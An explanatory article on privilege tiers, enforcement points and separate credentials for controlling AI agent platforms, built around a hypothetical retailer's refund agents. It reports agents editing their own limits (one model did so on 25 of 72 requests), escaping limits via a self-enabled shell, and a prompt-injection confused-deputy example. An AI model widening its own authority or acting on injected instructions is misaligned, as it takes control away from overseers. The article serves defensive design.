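# Privilege tiers and credential separation for controlling the configuration of autonomous agents

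## What an agent platform's configuration is and who can change it

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a customer database search or a call to a payment system. Organisations run their agents on an agent platform, the software that starts the agents, stores their settings and passes their actions to other systems. The stored settings make up the platform's configuration. They determine what an agent may do, where, for whom and under what checks, so whoever can change them controls the agents. Careful organisations therefore divide that power into privilege tiers, which are the levels of authority the platform requires for different operations. They also issue separate credentials for each tier. A credential is a key, token, certificate or login that proves who is making a request. With separate credentials, an agent can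 use its key to do its job but not to change its own limits.

Most of the ideas behind this arrangement date from the 1970s, when engineers had to stop people who shared a computer from reading or altering each other's files. Those ideas are harder to apply to agents. A phone app does a fixed set of tasks, which its developer can describe and an inspector can check against the code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has only a request in ordinary language and works out its procedure as it goes.

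### The parts of a platform

A hypothetical online retailer of household goods has 40 agents that handle refund requests, six operators who look after those agents, and three root administrators who can change the rules everyone else works under. Its configuration caps refunds by agents at 100 pounds per order.

Suppose a customer writes to say that an £80 kettle arrived cracked. The platform gives the model the message and descriptions of the agent's tools, which look up orders, send replies and issue refunds. The model cannot move money directly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes how such an exchange runs. The software shows the model its tools, the model emits a structured call, the host software executes the call, and the result goes back to the model to inform its next step.

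At the retailer, the call names the refund tool, an order number and the sum of 80 pounds. Before it reaches the payment system, it has to pass the enforcement point, which is code outside the model that checks each request and refuses those without authority. That code looks up the agent's identity record (the platform's entry for an agent or person, listing its owner, roles and credentials) and then the policy on refunds. A policy is a rule to allow, refuse or hold an action. The refund limit is 100 pounds, so the code lets the call through. The log records the agent, the order, the sum and the decision. If the call had been for 140 pounds, the code would have refused it, whatever the customer had told the agent.

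Apart from the model's reasoning, nearly everything in that sequence depends on stored settings: the tool list, the identity record, the credential the payment system accepts, the number 100, and the choice of which events to log. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) calls the software around a model its harness, and argues that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability came from changes to the harness rather than the base model. A person who edits the settings can also make an agent far more dangerous without touching the model, and any safety tests the retailer ran on the model alone will miss the difference.

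A line in the model's instructions, such as "never refund more than 100 pounds", is much weaker than an enforcement point, where code compares two numbers and gives the same answer on every try. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical guard that correctly denies unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time. If each try were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once, and attackers can improve those odds by searching for wordings that work.

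It does need something to compare. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues warn that rules about those actions make no sense, since no single click means "refund". They cite ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, which applies its rules to the web messages that the clicks produce. The retailer's case is easy because its refund tool takes the amount as a separate field.

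### Who is asking, and what they may do

The control plane is the part of a platform through which people change its configuration, as distinct from the part where agents do their work. A request to replace the number 100 with 150 goes through the control plane, whereas the kettle refund is part of the agents' work. Both requests may travel over the same network to the same servers, and sometimes to the same programming interface. The separation therefore depends on the authority the platform requires for each request, not on whether administrators have a separate screen.

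Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. Saltzer and Schroeder defined the two separately in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. If refund agent 17 presents its own key and asks the control plane for a higher refund limit, authentication succeeds but authorization should fail. If the retailer had given agents and administrators one shared key, the enforcement point could not tell them apart, and the request would go through.

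The second question is harder to answer for agents than for ordinary software because, as Surapani and colleagues observe, the model that chooses an action, the customer who asked for it, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be different parties. This can lead to the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. For example, a customer's email might contain the sentence "head office has approved 500 pounds for this order". If the model acts on this claim and the platform checks only the key, the payment system receives a properly signed request from the retailer and pays. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read, as both a way to bypass authorization and a weakness of the model.

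### Agents, operators and root administrators

Three groups make requests to the retailer's platform. The 40 agents look up orders, write replies and issue refunds. The six operators run the agents day to day within limits that others set; they might pause an agent that keeps misreading order numbers. The three root administrators can change those limits, including policies, identity records and other people's roles. For control of the agents, anyone whose login can edit policies is a root administrator, regardless of job title or seniority.

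Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties differently, in a hierarchy of principals with five layers. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so the unit of accountability. Layer 0 is the human whose request starts the work, here the customer. Layer 1 is the organisation that configures the agent, sets policies and provisions credentials. Layer 2 is the main agent, which plans the task, and layer 3 is any sub-agents it starts. Layer 4 is the tool endpoints, which are the databases, mailboxes and payment systems. Authority should only shrink as it passes down the layers. A request from layer 0 also doesn't override the organisation's rules, so if the customer asks for 500 pounds, the retailer's policy can still prohibit it.

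The hierarchy is a vocabulary that Surapani and colleagues propose, based on a review of 89 sources. It works well for following one refund from the customer's email to the payment, but it is less helpful for working out who may change the 100 pounds. Surapani and colleagues call the whole of layer 1 the "operator or deployer", which groups the six people who mind the agents with the three who can rewrite the policy. In the narrower sense that applies to the retailer, only the six are operators, and the three are root administrators.

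### The older principles

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. A refund agent does not need to delete orders, so its tool list contains no tool for deleting them. *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), repeats the rule as AC-6 and applies it both to users and to processes that act for them, a description that fits agents.

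The rule is hard to apply when an agent's tasks change. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that a developer tells to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs write access to one comment box and to nothing else in the developer's account. If the developer then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, and its working text by then includes whatever strangers have written on the page. That text could mislead software that used it to work out the new permissions. The retailer mostly avoids this problem because its agents do one narrow job, so a fixed list of permissions comes close to the smallest set they need. A fixed list would not work as well for an assistant with general office duties.

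Separation of privilege, also in Saltzer and Schroeder, is the principle that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs only one. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Banks use this method for safe-deposit boxes. At the retailer, changing the refund limit would require two root administrators.

Separation of duties divides functions among people, whereas separation of privilege requires several people for one act. In control AC-5, NIST asks organisations to identify the duties that need separating and to set access rights accordingly, so that abuse requires collusion. NIST adds that the people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. The root administrator who edits the refund policy should therefore have no power over the log that records the edit. If the retailer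 applies both principles and one of its three root administrators looks after the log, two remain for policy changes, and a rule that requires both will halt such changes whenever either is on holiday.

The idea of an enforcement point goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed that a legitimate user might be hostile and write programs to get round the controls. He proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every request, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. For the retailer, running on every request means that a refund from an overnight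 clean-up script goes through the same check as a refund from an agent.

Anderson tested existing systems against these requirements and found that they did not meet them. One was a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while doing work for a user. The operating system itself could not count as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. An agent platform has the same bypass problem if it lets maintenance scripts skip the enforcement point. Using a language model to judge each request creates the same verification problem, because nobody can test a model's behaviour completely.

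The reference monitor, as Anderson describes it, assumes that the system has correctly identified every user, that its physical security is adequate and that its communications are protected. Even an enforcement point that works perfectly will therefore accept commands from someone who has stolen a root administrator's login.

### Why raising the limit differs from issuing a refund

Issuing a refund and raising the refund limit both change a number in a database, but raising the limit deserves the higher tier, partly because it can lead to much larger losses. Suppose that each of the retailer's 40 agents handles 50 orders a day, or 2,000 orders in total. At the current limit, one wrong refund costs at most 100 pounds, so a day of wrong decisions on every order could cost 200,000 pounds. Raising the limit to 1,000 pounds raises that maximum daily loss to 2 million pounds, provided that the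 orders are large enough. The maximum stays there until somebody lowers the limit, which does not recover the money already paid.

Changing the refund limit differs in kind from issuing a refund, because the enforcement point checks each refund against the limit but has no further standard for checking the limit itself. With the limit at 100 pounds, it refuses a 900-pound refund and logs the refusal, which an operator can notice. If someone raises the limit to 1,000 pounds, it approves the same refund, and the approval looks like all the others. Scale alone doesn't distinguish the two actions, since raising the limit from 100 pounds to 101 would expose the retailer to a smaller loss than a day of careless refunds at the old limit. But a person who can set the limit to 101 pounds can usually set it to 10,000 with the same request. The retailer could add a rule that no one may set the limit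 above 150 pounds, but that rule is also a setting that somebody can change.

Saltzer and Schroeder described the same regress in file permissions. To find out whether a user, O'Hara, could read a file, they wrote, one has to check whether he has access now, then whether he can change the list of people with access, then whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. Their glossary defines hierarchical control as a scheme in which each record of authorization is governed by another authorization, so that the records form a tree. At the retailer, the three root administrators are at the top of the tree.

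The programs that edit permissions need as much protection as the check itself, for the same reason. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, noted that an attacker may directly target the file that lists a system's authorised users. He considered the programs that change authorizations security-sensitive, and expected them to belong in the system's protected core, the security kernel. Similarly, NIST's AC-6 restricts security functions to named people or roles, and these functions include setting permissions and choosing which events to audit. By that standard, an operator's login should not be able to change the refund limit, and an agent's key certainly should not. If the agent's key could change it, the agent would stay under 100 pounds only as long as its model left the limit alone, and models do widen their own limits when they can.

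## Which operations need the highest tier

Dispach, a program for running AI agents, keeps a list of the directories in which each agent may write. When one user requested a new file in the home directory, the agent's list didn't include that directory, so the agent added it and saved the file. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes the incident and reports how often models do this. With no safeguard, one leading model saved a change to its own limits on 25 of 72 requests. Dispach's agents make such changes with the same tool that sets their schedules and chooses their model. Editing a schedule is routine, but editing the list of writable directories changes the agent's authority. A platform's designers have to separate these two kinds of operation before they can decide who needs which credential.

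### A test for each operation

An operation belongs in the highest tier if a caller could use it to do any of these things:

- give a person or an agent authority that the caller lacks
- make the enforcement point let through requests it would otherwise refuse, by changing its code, the rules and records it reads, or the path that requests take to reach it
- change who has to approve an action, or alter, shorten or switch off the log
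- change who the root administrators are

The test covers every change an operation could make, whatever the caller intends. Suppose an operator wants to correct the spelling of the owner's name in agent 17's identity record. If the platform does this through a general "edit record" operation, even this harmless correction needs a root administrator, because the same operation can give the agent a new owner and a new role. The retailer's developers can avoid this by adding a separate operation that changes only display names. OpenClaw, a program that connects AI agents to people's devices and chat accounts, has a similar split. Under its *Operator scopes*, people with read-only access can edit their own display name and picture, but assigning roles or merging two profiles requires administrator access.

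Most read operations don't need the highest tier, since reading a policy doesn't change it. Reading stored keys is an exception, because a key works for anyone who has it. If the platform shows agent 17's key to an operator, the operator can issue refunds in the agent's name. OpenClaw has a separate permission for reading its voice settings with the secrets included.

### Finding the operations that people miss

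Listing the operations on the administrative screens isn't enough, because someone who cannot change a setting may still be able to change whatever controls it, as Saltzer and Schroeder's example of O'Hara's file shows. A short procedure can trace those connections to their end.

1. List the objects that decide authority. At the retailer these are the policies, the identity records, the tool lists, the credentials, the approval rules, the list of root administrators, the log and the code of the enforcement point.
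2. For each object, write down every operation that could alter it in a way the test covers, including operations outside the platform itself.
3. For each of those operations, write down what controls it: the scripts it runs, the files it reads, the login it needs and the list of people who may start it. Add these to the list of objects.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a complete pass adds nothing.

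Each pass can only add to the list, and a platform has a finite number of objects and operations, so the procedure always finishes. The finished list is the closure of the starting one, so no operation outside the finished list can loosen anything on it.

For the refund limit, the retailer's first pass finds the obvious operation, editing the number on the policy screen. If the policies are text files in the platform's code repository, and a deployment pipeline (a chain of scripts that builds software from its source code and installs it) copies them to the live system, deploying a new version can also change the limit. The second pass therefore adds whatever controls deployment: the repository's main branch, the pipeline's scripts and the credential the pipeline uses to log in to the live servers. The third pass adds the settings of the code-hosting site, because its administrator decides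 who may merge changes into the main branch. The list now includes developers who have never opened the policy screen, any of whom could set the limit to 10,000 pounds with a one-line edit. The retailer has to treat them as root administrators or move the policies somewhere they can't reach.

According to AWS's *Security*, ABCA, a sample platform for coding agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), keeps its custom policies in source code, and they reach the live system only when somebody deploys them. This prevents requests to the running platform from rewriting a policy, but it also means that anyone with permission to deploy can set policy. The platform treats the policies it loads as trusted, and AWS warns that it would have to re-evaluate this trust if the platform ever accepted policy text uploaded by users.

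ABCA's agents write code, so the procedure applies to them too. Each agent can change one branch of one repository and propose a merge, but it can't merge its own proposal, edit the deployment pipeline or change the rules that protect the main branch. If the repository contained the platform's own source code, only those restrictions would keep the agent out of the highest tier.

Backups are easier to overlook, since restoring one looks like repair work. An earlier version of AWS's *Security* describes recovering a damaged table of task records by restoring a copy to a new table, then changing the table name in the configuration. The copy can come from any second of the previous 35 days. If the retailer stored its policies this way, whoever restored the backup could bring back a 500-pound refund limit from last month, or the login of a root administrator who has since left. Changing the table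 name gives the caller even more power, because it could point the platform at a table that the caller has filled in by hand. Restoring a backup, writing to the backup storage and changing the table name therefore all need the highest tier.

The procedure eventually leads to people outside the organisation. The cloud provider's staff can alter the retailer's servers, and none of the retailer's tiers restrict them. The retailer can only record them as parties it trusts, much as Anderson's reference monitor assumes physical security.

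### Microsoft's top tier

Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* addresses the same problem for ordinary company networks. Its highest tier, Tier 0, covers the whole control plane, including identity systems, centralised access enforcement and network controls. Tier 1 covers the management of IT systems and individual workloads, and Tier 2 covers the routes by which users and applications get in.

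Identity systems and access enforcement meet the test directly. The test's wording does not include network controls, but the closure procedure identifies them. For example, if the payment system accepts calls only from the enforcement point's network address, a person who can edit the firewall can let calls bypass that point. Microsoft's three examples do not include logs or approval rules, although its list is open-ended. Both belong in the highest tier for agents because a person who can erase the log can hide the misuse of every other power, and a person who can edit the approval rules can approve their own requests.

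Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* contains the principle behind the closure procedure. Nobody should be able to control a higher plane from a lower one, either by an attack or by abusing a legitimate process, and organisations should audit continuously for settings that allow it by accident. Deployments and restores are legitimate processes that can be abused in this way. The audits need to be continuous because the retailer's list goes out of date as soon as it installs a second pipeline or a new backup service. AdminDroid, a software vendor, describes Tier 0 as the systems and accounts that directly or indirectly control identity and security, and includes backup servers in it.

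Microsoft defines privilege more broadly for individual roles. In Entra ID, its cloud identity service, a role is privileged if its holder can delegate management to others, modify credentials or access policies, or reach restricted data. An operator who copies 2,000 customers' addresses has caused a serious breach, but the agents' limits have not changed, so under the test this access does not need the highest tier and is covered by the retailer's privacy rules instead.

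### Twelve operations at the retailer

With two administrative tiers, operator and root administrator, the retailer's operations sort as follows.

| Operation | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a policy | Root administrator | The enforcement point applies whatever the policy contains. |
| Raising the refund limit | Root administrator | Agents can then pay sums that the enforcement point used to refuse. |
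| Creating an agent identity | Root administrator | The new record can carry any role, including one its creator lacks. |
| Changing an identity's owner or role | Root administrator | A new role brings new authority, and a new owner gains control of the agent. |
| Issuing a credential | Root administrator | Whoever holds the key can act as the identity it belongs to. |
| Adding a tool | Root administrator | The tool may do things that no existing policy covers. |
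| Changing the model | Operator, from an approved list | The refund limit binds every model equally, but safety tests on one model don't carry over to another. |
| Editing the log's retention period | Root administrator who does not edit policies | A shorter period deletes evidence. |
| Pausing an agent | Operator | The agent loses authority and nobody gains any. |
| Resuming a paused agent | Operator, unless a root administrator paused it | The agent returns to its existing limits, but an operator should not overrule a root administrator's stop. |
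| Deploying a new version of the platform | Root administrator | The new version can replace both the policies and the code that applies them. |
| Restoring a configuration backup | Root administrator | Old limits, roles and administrators come back with it. |

Changing the model is the least obvious entry. A worse model may send ruder replies and approve more refunds that it should have refused, but it still can't refund more than 100 pounds on an order, so by the strict test an operator could choose any model. Limiting the choice to an approved list is an extra precaution. The list also guards against changes to the network address to which the platform sends its model requests, which "model settings" can include. Whoever runs the server at that address receives the agent's working text and chooses its next action. In Dispach, agents may change their own model settings, but Hossain and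 Mahmud added the provider's address to the protected fields in October 2026, after their main measurements.

### How published schemes sort the same operations

OpenClaw divides administrative access into ten scopes, which are named bundles of permission. Five of them cover most of the ground:

- Read gives access to status, lists, logs and conversations.
- Write lets its holder send messages, invoke tools and pass ordinary commands to connected devices, and it includes read.
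- Approvals lets its holder answer requests to run commands or plugins.
- Pairing lets its holder approve, reject and remove devices.
- Admin includes every other scope, and OpenClaw requires it for changing configuration, installing updates and granting high-risk approvals.

The scopes are only the first check. A caller with the write scope can send chat messages, but OpenClaw also requires the admin scope if the message is a command to change a setting. A caller with the pairing scope can approve a new device only for scopes that the caller already holds. This rule implements the test's condition about granting authority in code. If a device offers its functions to agents, the scopes needed to approve it depend on what it can do. Approving a device with no commands requires only the pairing scope, approving one with ordinary commands also requires write, and approving one that can run system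 commands requires admin.

The approvals scope shows why answering a request belongs in a lower tier than deciding who answers it. An operator who approves a 140-pound refund under a policy that sends such refunds to operators is using authority that a root administrator has already given. Removing the need for approval would change the policy, so it belongs in the higher tier.

OpenClaw is less strict about records than the test is. A caller with the write scope can archive a conversation and then delete it from the archive. An organisation that relies on conversations as evidence would want to reserve deletion for administrators. OpenClaw describes its scopes as a guardrail among people who trust one another, and recommends separate installations for those who don't.

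Hossain and Mahmud address a narrower problem, which is what an agent may change about itself. They sort Dispach's settings into three classes:

- Capability fields determine what the agent can do, and include its enabled tools, schedules and model settings.
- Scope fields determine where it can act and who can reach it, and include its writable directories and the list of people who may send it messages.
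- Gate fields control the checks themselves, such as the list of forbidden commands.

An agent may change its capability fields but not its scope or gate fields. In the measured version, a check inside the configuration tool protected six fields, none of which concerned a log. The check refuses changes to scope even when the agent's owner asks for them in conversation, because the tool can't distinguish the owner from a stranger whose message arrived through a chat channel. If an agent could add names to the list of permitted senders, for example, it might do so because of the message it was reading. Owners who want a wider scope have to edit the settings file directly.

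The classes are easy to apply because each setting belongs to a fixed class, but they depend on somebody assigning every setting correctly. By October 2026 the protected list had grown from six fields to nine categories, which also cover the owner's connected accounts and the choice of which skills may run code. The closure procedure would help find such additions earlier because it starts from what a change can lead to.

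In *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future*, Kunkel and Doosthosseini (2026) divide an assistant's access to the application around it into six levels. At level 0 the assistant sees only the current conversation. At level 1 it explains features, at level 2 it reads titles and settings, and at level 3 it reads the content of other conversations. At level 4 it makes changes that the user has confirmed, and at level 5 it carries out several changes on its own. Their prototype, an assistant inside a chat program, covers the first three levels and much of the fourth.

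The ladder measures how independently an assistant acts. Kunkel and Doosthosseini find that this isn't enough for general-purpose agent software, where an agent can change its own settings. An agent that shortens its replies and one that switches off its own approval rule may each make one confirmed change, so both would be at level 4. Kunkel and Doosthosseini therefore also classify changes by the type of setting affected: behavioural (including verbosity), state (including memory), capability (tools and network access) or authority (permissions, approval rules and the sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent's commands run). They label an agent's confirmed changes to its own settings 4S and its lasting autonomous changes 5S.

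In their view, a 4S change to an authority setting is more dangerous than many level 5 changes to a user's files and conversations. They treat changes to capability and authority settings as changes to the control plane, and say the software must never let an assistant approve a change to its own authority. The assistant may propose one, but a separate policy layer or a person should apply it. This is a design argument, since their prototype is a chat program and they did not test the rule on agents that configure themselves. It is still persuasive, because an agent that approves its own request provides no independent check.

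AWS's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes a sample document-processing platform that uses "configuration" in a different sense. People with the Author role can edit the configuration, but only those with the Admin role can manage users. This division is reasonable if the configuration only describes how to read an invoice. If it also contained the limits on an agent, every Author would count as a root administrator under the test.

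### Is enabling a tool routine?

The schemes treat tools differently. Dispach lets an agent enable its own tools. OpenClaw requires the admin scope for changes to stored configuration, and Kunkel and Doosthosseini count tools as part of the control plane.

Dispach's rule has a sensible purpose, since an assistant that can't set a reminder without an administrator isn't much use. Enabling a tool also needn't loosen any other limit. For example, a tool that writes files can still write only in the permitted directories, as long as the platform checks every tool against the same list.

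That condition fails for a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent types. An agent with a shell can open the settings file and rewrite its own limits without using the configuration tool. Hossain and Mahmud acknowledge that Dispach permits enabling a shell as a capability change, and that a deployment relying on their check must not give the agent one. In the public release, some tools work as soon as the agent enables them, so an agent could enable a shell and escape its limits in one session. Enabling a shell is therefore a highest-tier operation by the test, even though its setting looks the same as the one for a calendar.

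Less dramatic tools can cause the same problem. Suppose the retailer adds a tool that sends customers gift cards. The refund policy caps refunds at 100 pounds but doesn't cover gift cards, so an agent could send one for 500 pounds without any policy changing. A tool that looks up a parcel's location doesn't create this risk.

The retailer can have root administrators add tools to the platform's catalogue, after writing policies for them, and let operators switch those tools on and off for individual agents. A root administrator would then have to decide on a gift-card limit before adding the gift-card tool, but an operator could give parcel tracking to agent 17. An agent shouldn't be able to switch on its own tools, even from the catalogue, unless root administrators have allowed them for every agent of its kind. AWS makes a similar division in its design for ABCA, which gives every repository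 a small default set of tools and requires a separate opt-in for plugins and external tool servers.

### Stopping an agent and widening its authority

Operators can pause agents because speed matters more for a stop than for almost any other administrative act. Suppose a faulty update makes all 40 agents grant every refund at the full 100 pounds. At 2,000 orders over an eight-hour day, the retailer could lose 25,000 pounds an hour. If only root administrators could stop the agents, and the nearest one were an hour away, the retailer could lose that amount before anyone intervened. A mistaken pause, by contrast, makes some customers wait longer for a reply. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, regards the time taken to stop an autonomous agent as the one operational metric that security leaders need.

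Engineers have also designed automatic systems that make privileges harder to gain than to lose. A design on AWS's architecture blog gives each agent a trust score out of 100 and allows it more freedom as the score rises. Between 41 and 70, an agent works under supervision, and a person approves its high-risk actions. From 71 to 90, it can execute and modify, and people review anomalies. An agent must stay above 76 for a whole measuring period to move up to this range, but it is demoted immediately at 71. The five-point gap stops an agent near the boundary from switching back and forth.

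Automatic promotion still has to pass the test. Since the score determines how much authority an agent has, the closure includes the formula, the thresholds and the records from which the platform computes the score. An agent that could edit its own performance records could promote itself.

One good objection to letting operators stop anything they like is that a thief with a stolen operator login could pause all 40 agents and leave 2,000 customers a day without an answer. The retailer could forbid operators from pausing more than ten agents at once, but that limit would hinder them in the emergency where the retailer loses 25,000 pounds an hour. Alerting the root administrators immediately is a better precaution, since they can cancel the login and resume the agents.

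Agents that check other agents are a harder case. If agent 40 reviews refunds for fraud, pausing it may remove a safeguard, and an operator could pause it to get a dishonest refund through. This pause changes who has to approve an action, so it meets the test. The retailer can either reserve the pause for root administrators or make the platform hold all refunds while agent 40 is paused. ABCA takes the safer approach with its own checks by denying every tool call when the policy engine is unavailable.

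Operators should be able to stop agents doing ordinary work, but not the people or programs that oversee that work. Cancelling a root administrator's login only takes authority away, but it also changes who holds root. If an operator could cancel two of the retailer's three root logins, the remaining administrator would have nobody to check their actions or cover for them when they were ill.

### Why software can't always tell narrower from wider

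If stopping an agent needs less authority than widening its powers, a platform could let operators make any change that tightens a limit and send only loosening changes to root administrators, but it would have to distinguish the two. This is easy for a refund limit, where going from 100 to 80 is a tightening, but not for many other settings.

One list of tools is narrower than another only if the other contains everything on it. If an operator replaces "look up orders, issue refunds" with "look up orders, send gift cards", neither list contains the other, and the platform would need data on how much harm each tool could do to determine which is safer. Some settings have no order at all. For example, one of Dispach's protected fields holds the name of the place where the program finds the token that callers must present, and comparing two names doesn't show which token is harder to steal.

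Other changes look like restrictions but give the agent more freedom. Deleting an entry from a list of forbidden commands is one example. Similarly, if the retailer limits agents in a trial group to refunds of 20 pounds, removing the group from agent 17's record raises its limit to 100 pounds. A single edit can also tighten and loosen controls at once. In Hossain and Mahmud's test set-up, an agent could change the list of permitted senders only by replacing the whole list of chat channels, so one edit might remove a former colleague and add a stranger.

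Hossain and Mahmud therefore made their check refuse every change to five of the six protected fields, whatever the new value. The sixth field controls what happens when the agent tries to change something after reading untrusted text. For this field, the check refuses only the value "allow", which switches that safeguard off, because the unsafe choice is easy to recognise. The drawback of the simpler rule for the other five fields is that an owner has to edit the file by hand to shorten the list of permitted senders.

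A platform can sometimes avoid the comparison altogether by storing two settings in place of one. Root administrators set a permission ceiling, a limit on what an identity can ever do whatever permissions it later receives. Operators set their own working limit, and the enforcement point applies the lower of the two:

effective limit = min(root administrators' ceiling, operators' limit)

With a ceiling of 100 pounds and a working limit of 40, agents can refund up to 40 pounds. If an operator sets the working limit to 10,000 by mistake, agents can still refund only up to 100. Operators can tighten the limit overnight and restore it in the morning without calling anyone, and the software doesn't need to check whether a change raises or lowers it. When the ceiling and working limit are lists, the platform can allow only the entries that appear on both. OpenClaw applies this rule to its named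 roles, so a role's list of scopes can remove permissions that a connection already has but never add any.

This works when both settings express permission in the same terms. It doesn't help with free-form policies, where one rule may cancel an exception in another. For rules written in a general-purpose programming language, no program can decide in every case whether the new version permits something the old one refused. Such policies belong entirely in the highest tier, as does any setting not yet classified. OpenClaw requires the admin scope for unknown fields when a caller edits a conversation's settings, and Dispach's configuration tool refuses any setting that its developers haven't explicitly listed.

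### The cost of a crowded top tier

Putting every operation in the highest tier takes up administrators' time and can weaken security. Suppose the retailer handles 60 configuration requests a week, only 15 of which meet the test, and two root administrators each spend ten minutes on every request they review. Reviewing all 60 would take 20 hours of their combined time a week, compared with five hours for the 15 that need them. The retailer would soon want a fourth root administrator, then a fifth, and each new root login is another that someone could steal. Administrators would also be more likely to approve the 15 important requests without careful review if they were mixed in with 45 trivial ones.

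Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Roles to Manage AI* warns that organisations that don't plan their roles fall back on Global Administrator, one of the most powerful roles in Entra ID, to manage AI. Microsoft instead matches each of 19 responsibilities to narrower roles. For example, an Agent ID Administrator creates and disables agent identities, while a Conditional Access Administrator writes access policies for agents.

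The table puts both creating identities and editing policies in the highest tier, but different administrators can hold those powers. A login's tier determines how well the retailer protects it, and its role determines what it can do. The retailer can put one root administrator in charge of the identity records, another in charge of the policies and a third in charge of the log, and give all three logins the strongest protection. A thief who steals the identity administrator's login then can't directly edit the refund policy. The closure procedure is still necessary, because if that login can create an identity with the policy administrator's role, the thief can use the new identity to edit the policy.

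In *Managing Privileged Roles in Microsoft Entra ID*, the security consultancy TrustedSec found that Microsoft's default protections for administrators omit some roles that Microsoft marks as privileged and cover some that it doesn't. TrustedSec asked whether an Application Developer needs the same protection as a Global Administrator, and drew up its own tiers in response.

Splitting broad operations into narrower ones shortens the list of operations that need the highest tier without weakening protection. The retailer's root administrators could approve a template for refund agents with a fixed role, a fixed set of tools and a maximum of 45 agents. An operator could then create a forty-first agent from the template before a busy weekend. The maximum matters because each agent can pay out up to 5,000 pounds a day, so an operator who could create unlimited agents could increase the retailer's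 losses without changing the refund limit.

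## Separate credentials for agents, operators and root administrators

If an operator at the retailer creates a new agent and gives it a copy of her own login, the agent has an operator's authority, no matter how carefully the root administrators sorted operations into tiers. The retailer therefore issues different kinds of credentials to agents, operators and root administrators, and keeps one root credential for the few tasks that no other login permits.

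| | Agent | Operator | Root administrator | Root credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A token tied to that agent's identity record | A login in the person's own name, with a second factor | An extra login, separate from the person's everyday one, with a hardware key | A password and a second factor |
| Where it is kept | With the host software, out of the model's reach | With the person, never in a file or script | With the person, for use on a device reserved for administration | The password with one group of people, the second factor with another |
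| How long it lasts | Minutes, with automatic renewal | One shift | One hour per task | Until someone replaces it |
| Who issues it | The platform, from a record or template that a root administrator approved | A root administrator | A different root administrator | The cloud provider, when the retailer opens its account |
| What it must be unable to do | Change the configuration, create agents or take on a person's role | Loosen a limit, read stored keys or issue logins | Run agents or edit the log of its own changes | Work from a script or for one person alone |

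A second factor is an additional proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, that a thief who knows only the password doesn't have. After the model chooses a call, the host software attaches the agent's token to it. The model never receives the token, so a customer's email can't cause it to include the token in a reply.

### Separating identities and separating permissions

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* distinguishes identity separation from permission separation, which organisations often confuse. Identity separation means that an agent works under an identity no person uses. Permission separation means that this identity has only the permissions its tasks require and never inherits a person's.

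The retailer could easily give its agents narrow permissions without separate identities, or the reverse. Suppose all 40 agents share a service account that can only look up orders, send replies and issue refunds. If 30 suspicious refunds go out overnight, the log lists the same account for all of them, and the retailer has to stop every agent to be sure of stopping the faulty one. Now suppose each agent has its own identity, but a developer saved time by copying an operator's permissions to all of them. The retailer can trace each action to one agent, but agent 17 can resume an agent that an operator has just paused.

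On AWS, a role is an identity with permissions but no password. A person or program assumes the role and receives temporary credentials for it. Roles suit agents well, but an agent with a narrow role may be able to assume a wider one, including a role meant for people. AWS recommends two barriers. The first is the trust policy on each human role, which lists who may assume it and should leave agents out. The second is an organisation-wide permission ceiling that stops any identity tagged as an agent from assuming a role tagged for human operators. If a developer mistakenly allows an agent in a trust policy, the second barrier still blocks it.

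The second barrier doesn't cover an agent role that somebody forgot to tag, and anyone who can remove a tag can remove the barrier for that agent. The closure procedure therefore reserves editing these tags for the highest tier. AWS also warns that the tags don't appear in every kind of log entry, and advises including the agent's name in its role name so that investigators can search for that instead.

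When an agent works for a customer, its credentials also need to identify that customer. In AWS's design, the agent receives a token that identifies both of them, and it never takes over the customer's own login. The retailer's payment system could then block agent 17 from refunding somebody else's order while it helps this customer. The platform creates the token by verifying the customer's sign-in, so the method works for a chat on the retailer's website, but not for the kettle complaint if it arrived by email, because an email carries no sign-in to verify.

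### How Microsoft Entra Agent ID identifies an agent

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a part of Entra ID that became generally available in May 2026, has a separate type of identity for agents. It spreads the information about each agent over several objects:

- The blueprint is a template that holds the credentials and lists the permissions that agents may inherit.
- The blueprint principal represents the blueprint inside one organisation and creates agents there.
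- The agent identity is the account under which an agent works, and it holds the agent's permissions.
- The agent user is an optional second account for services that accept only users, such as a mailbox.

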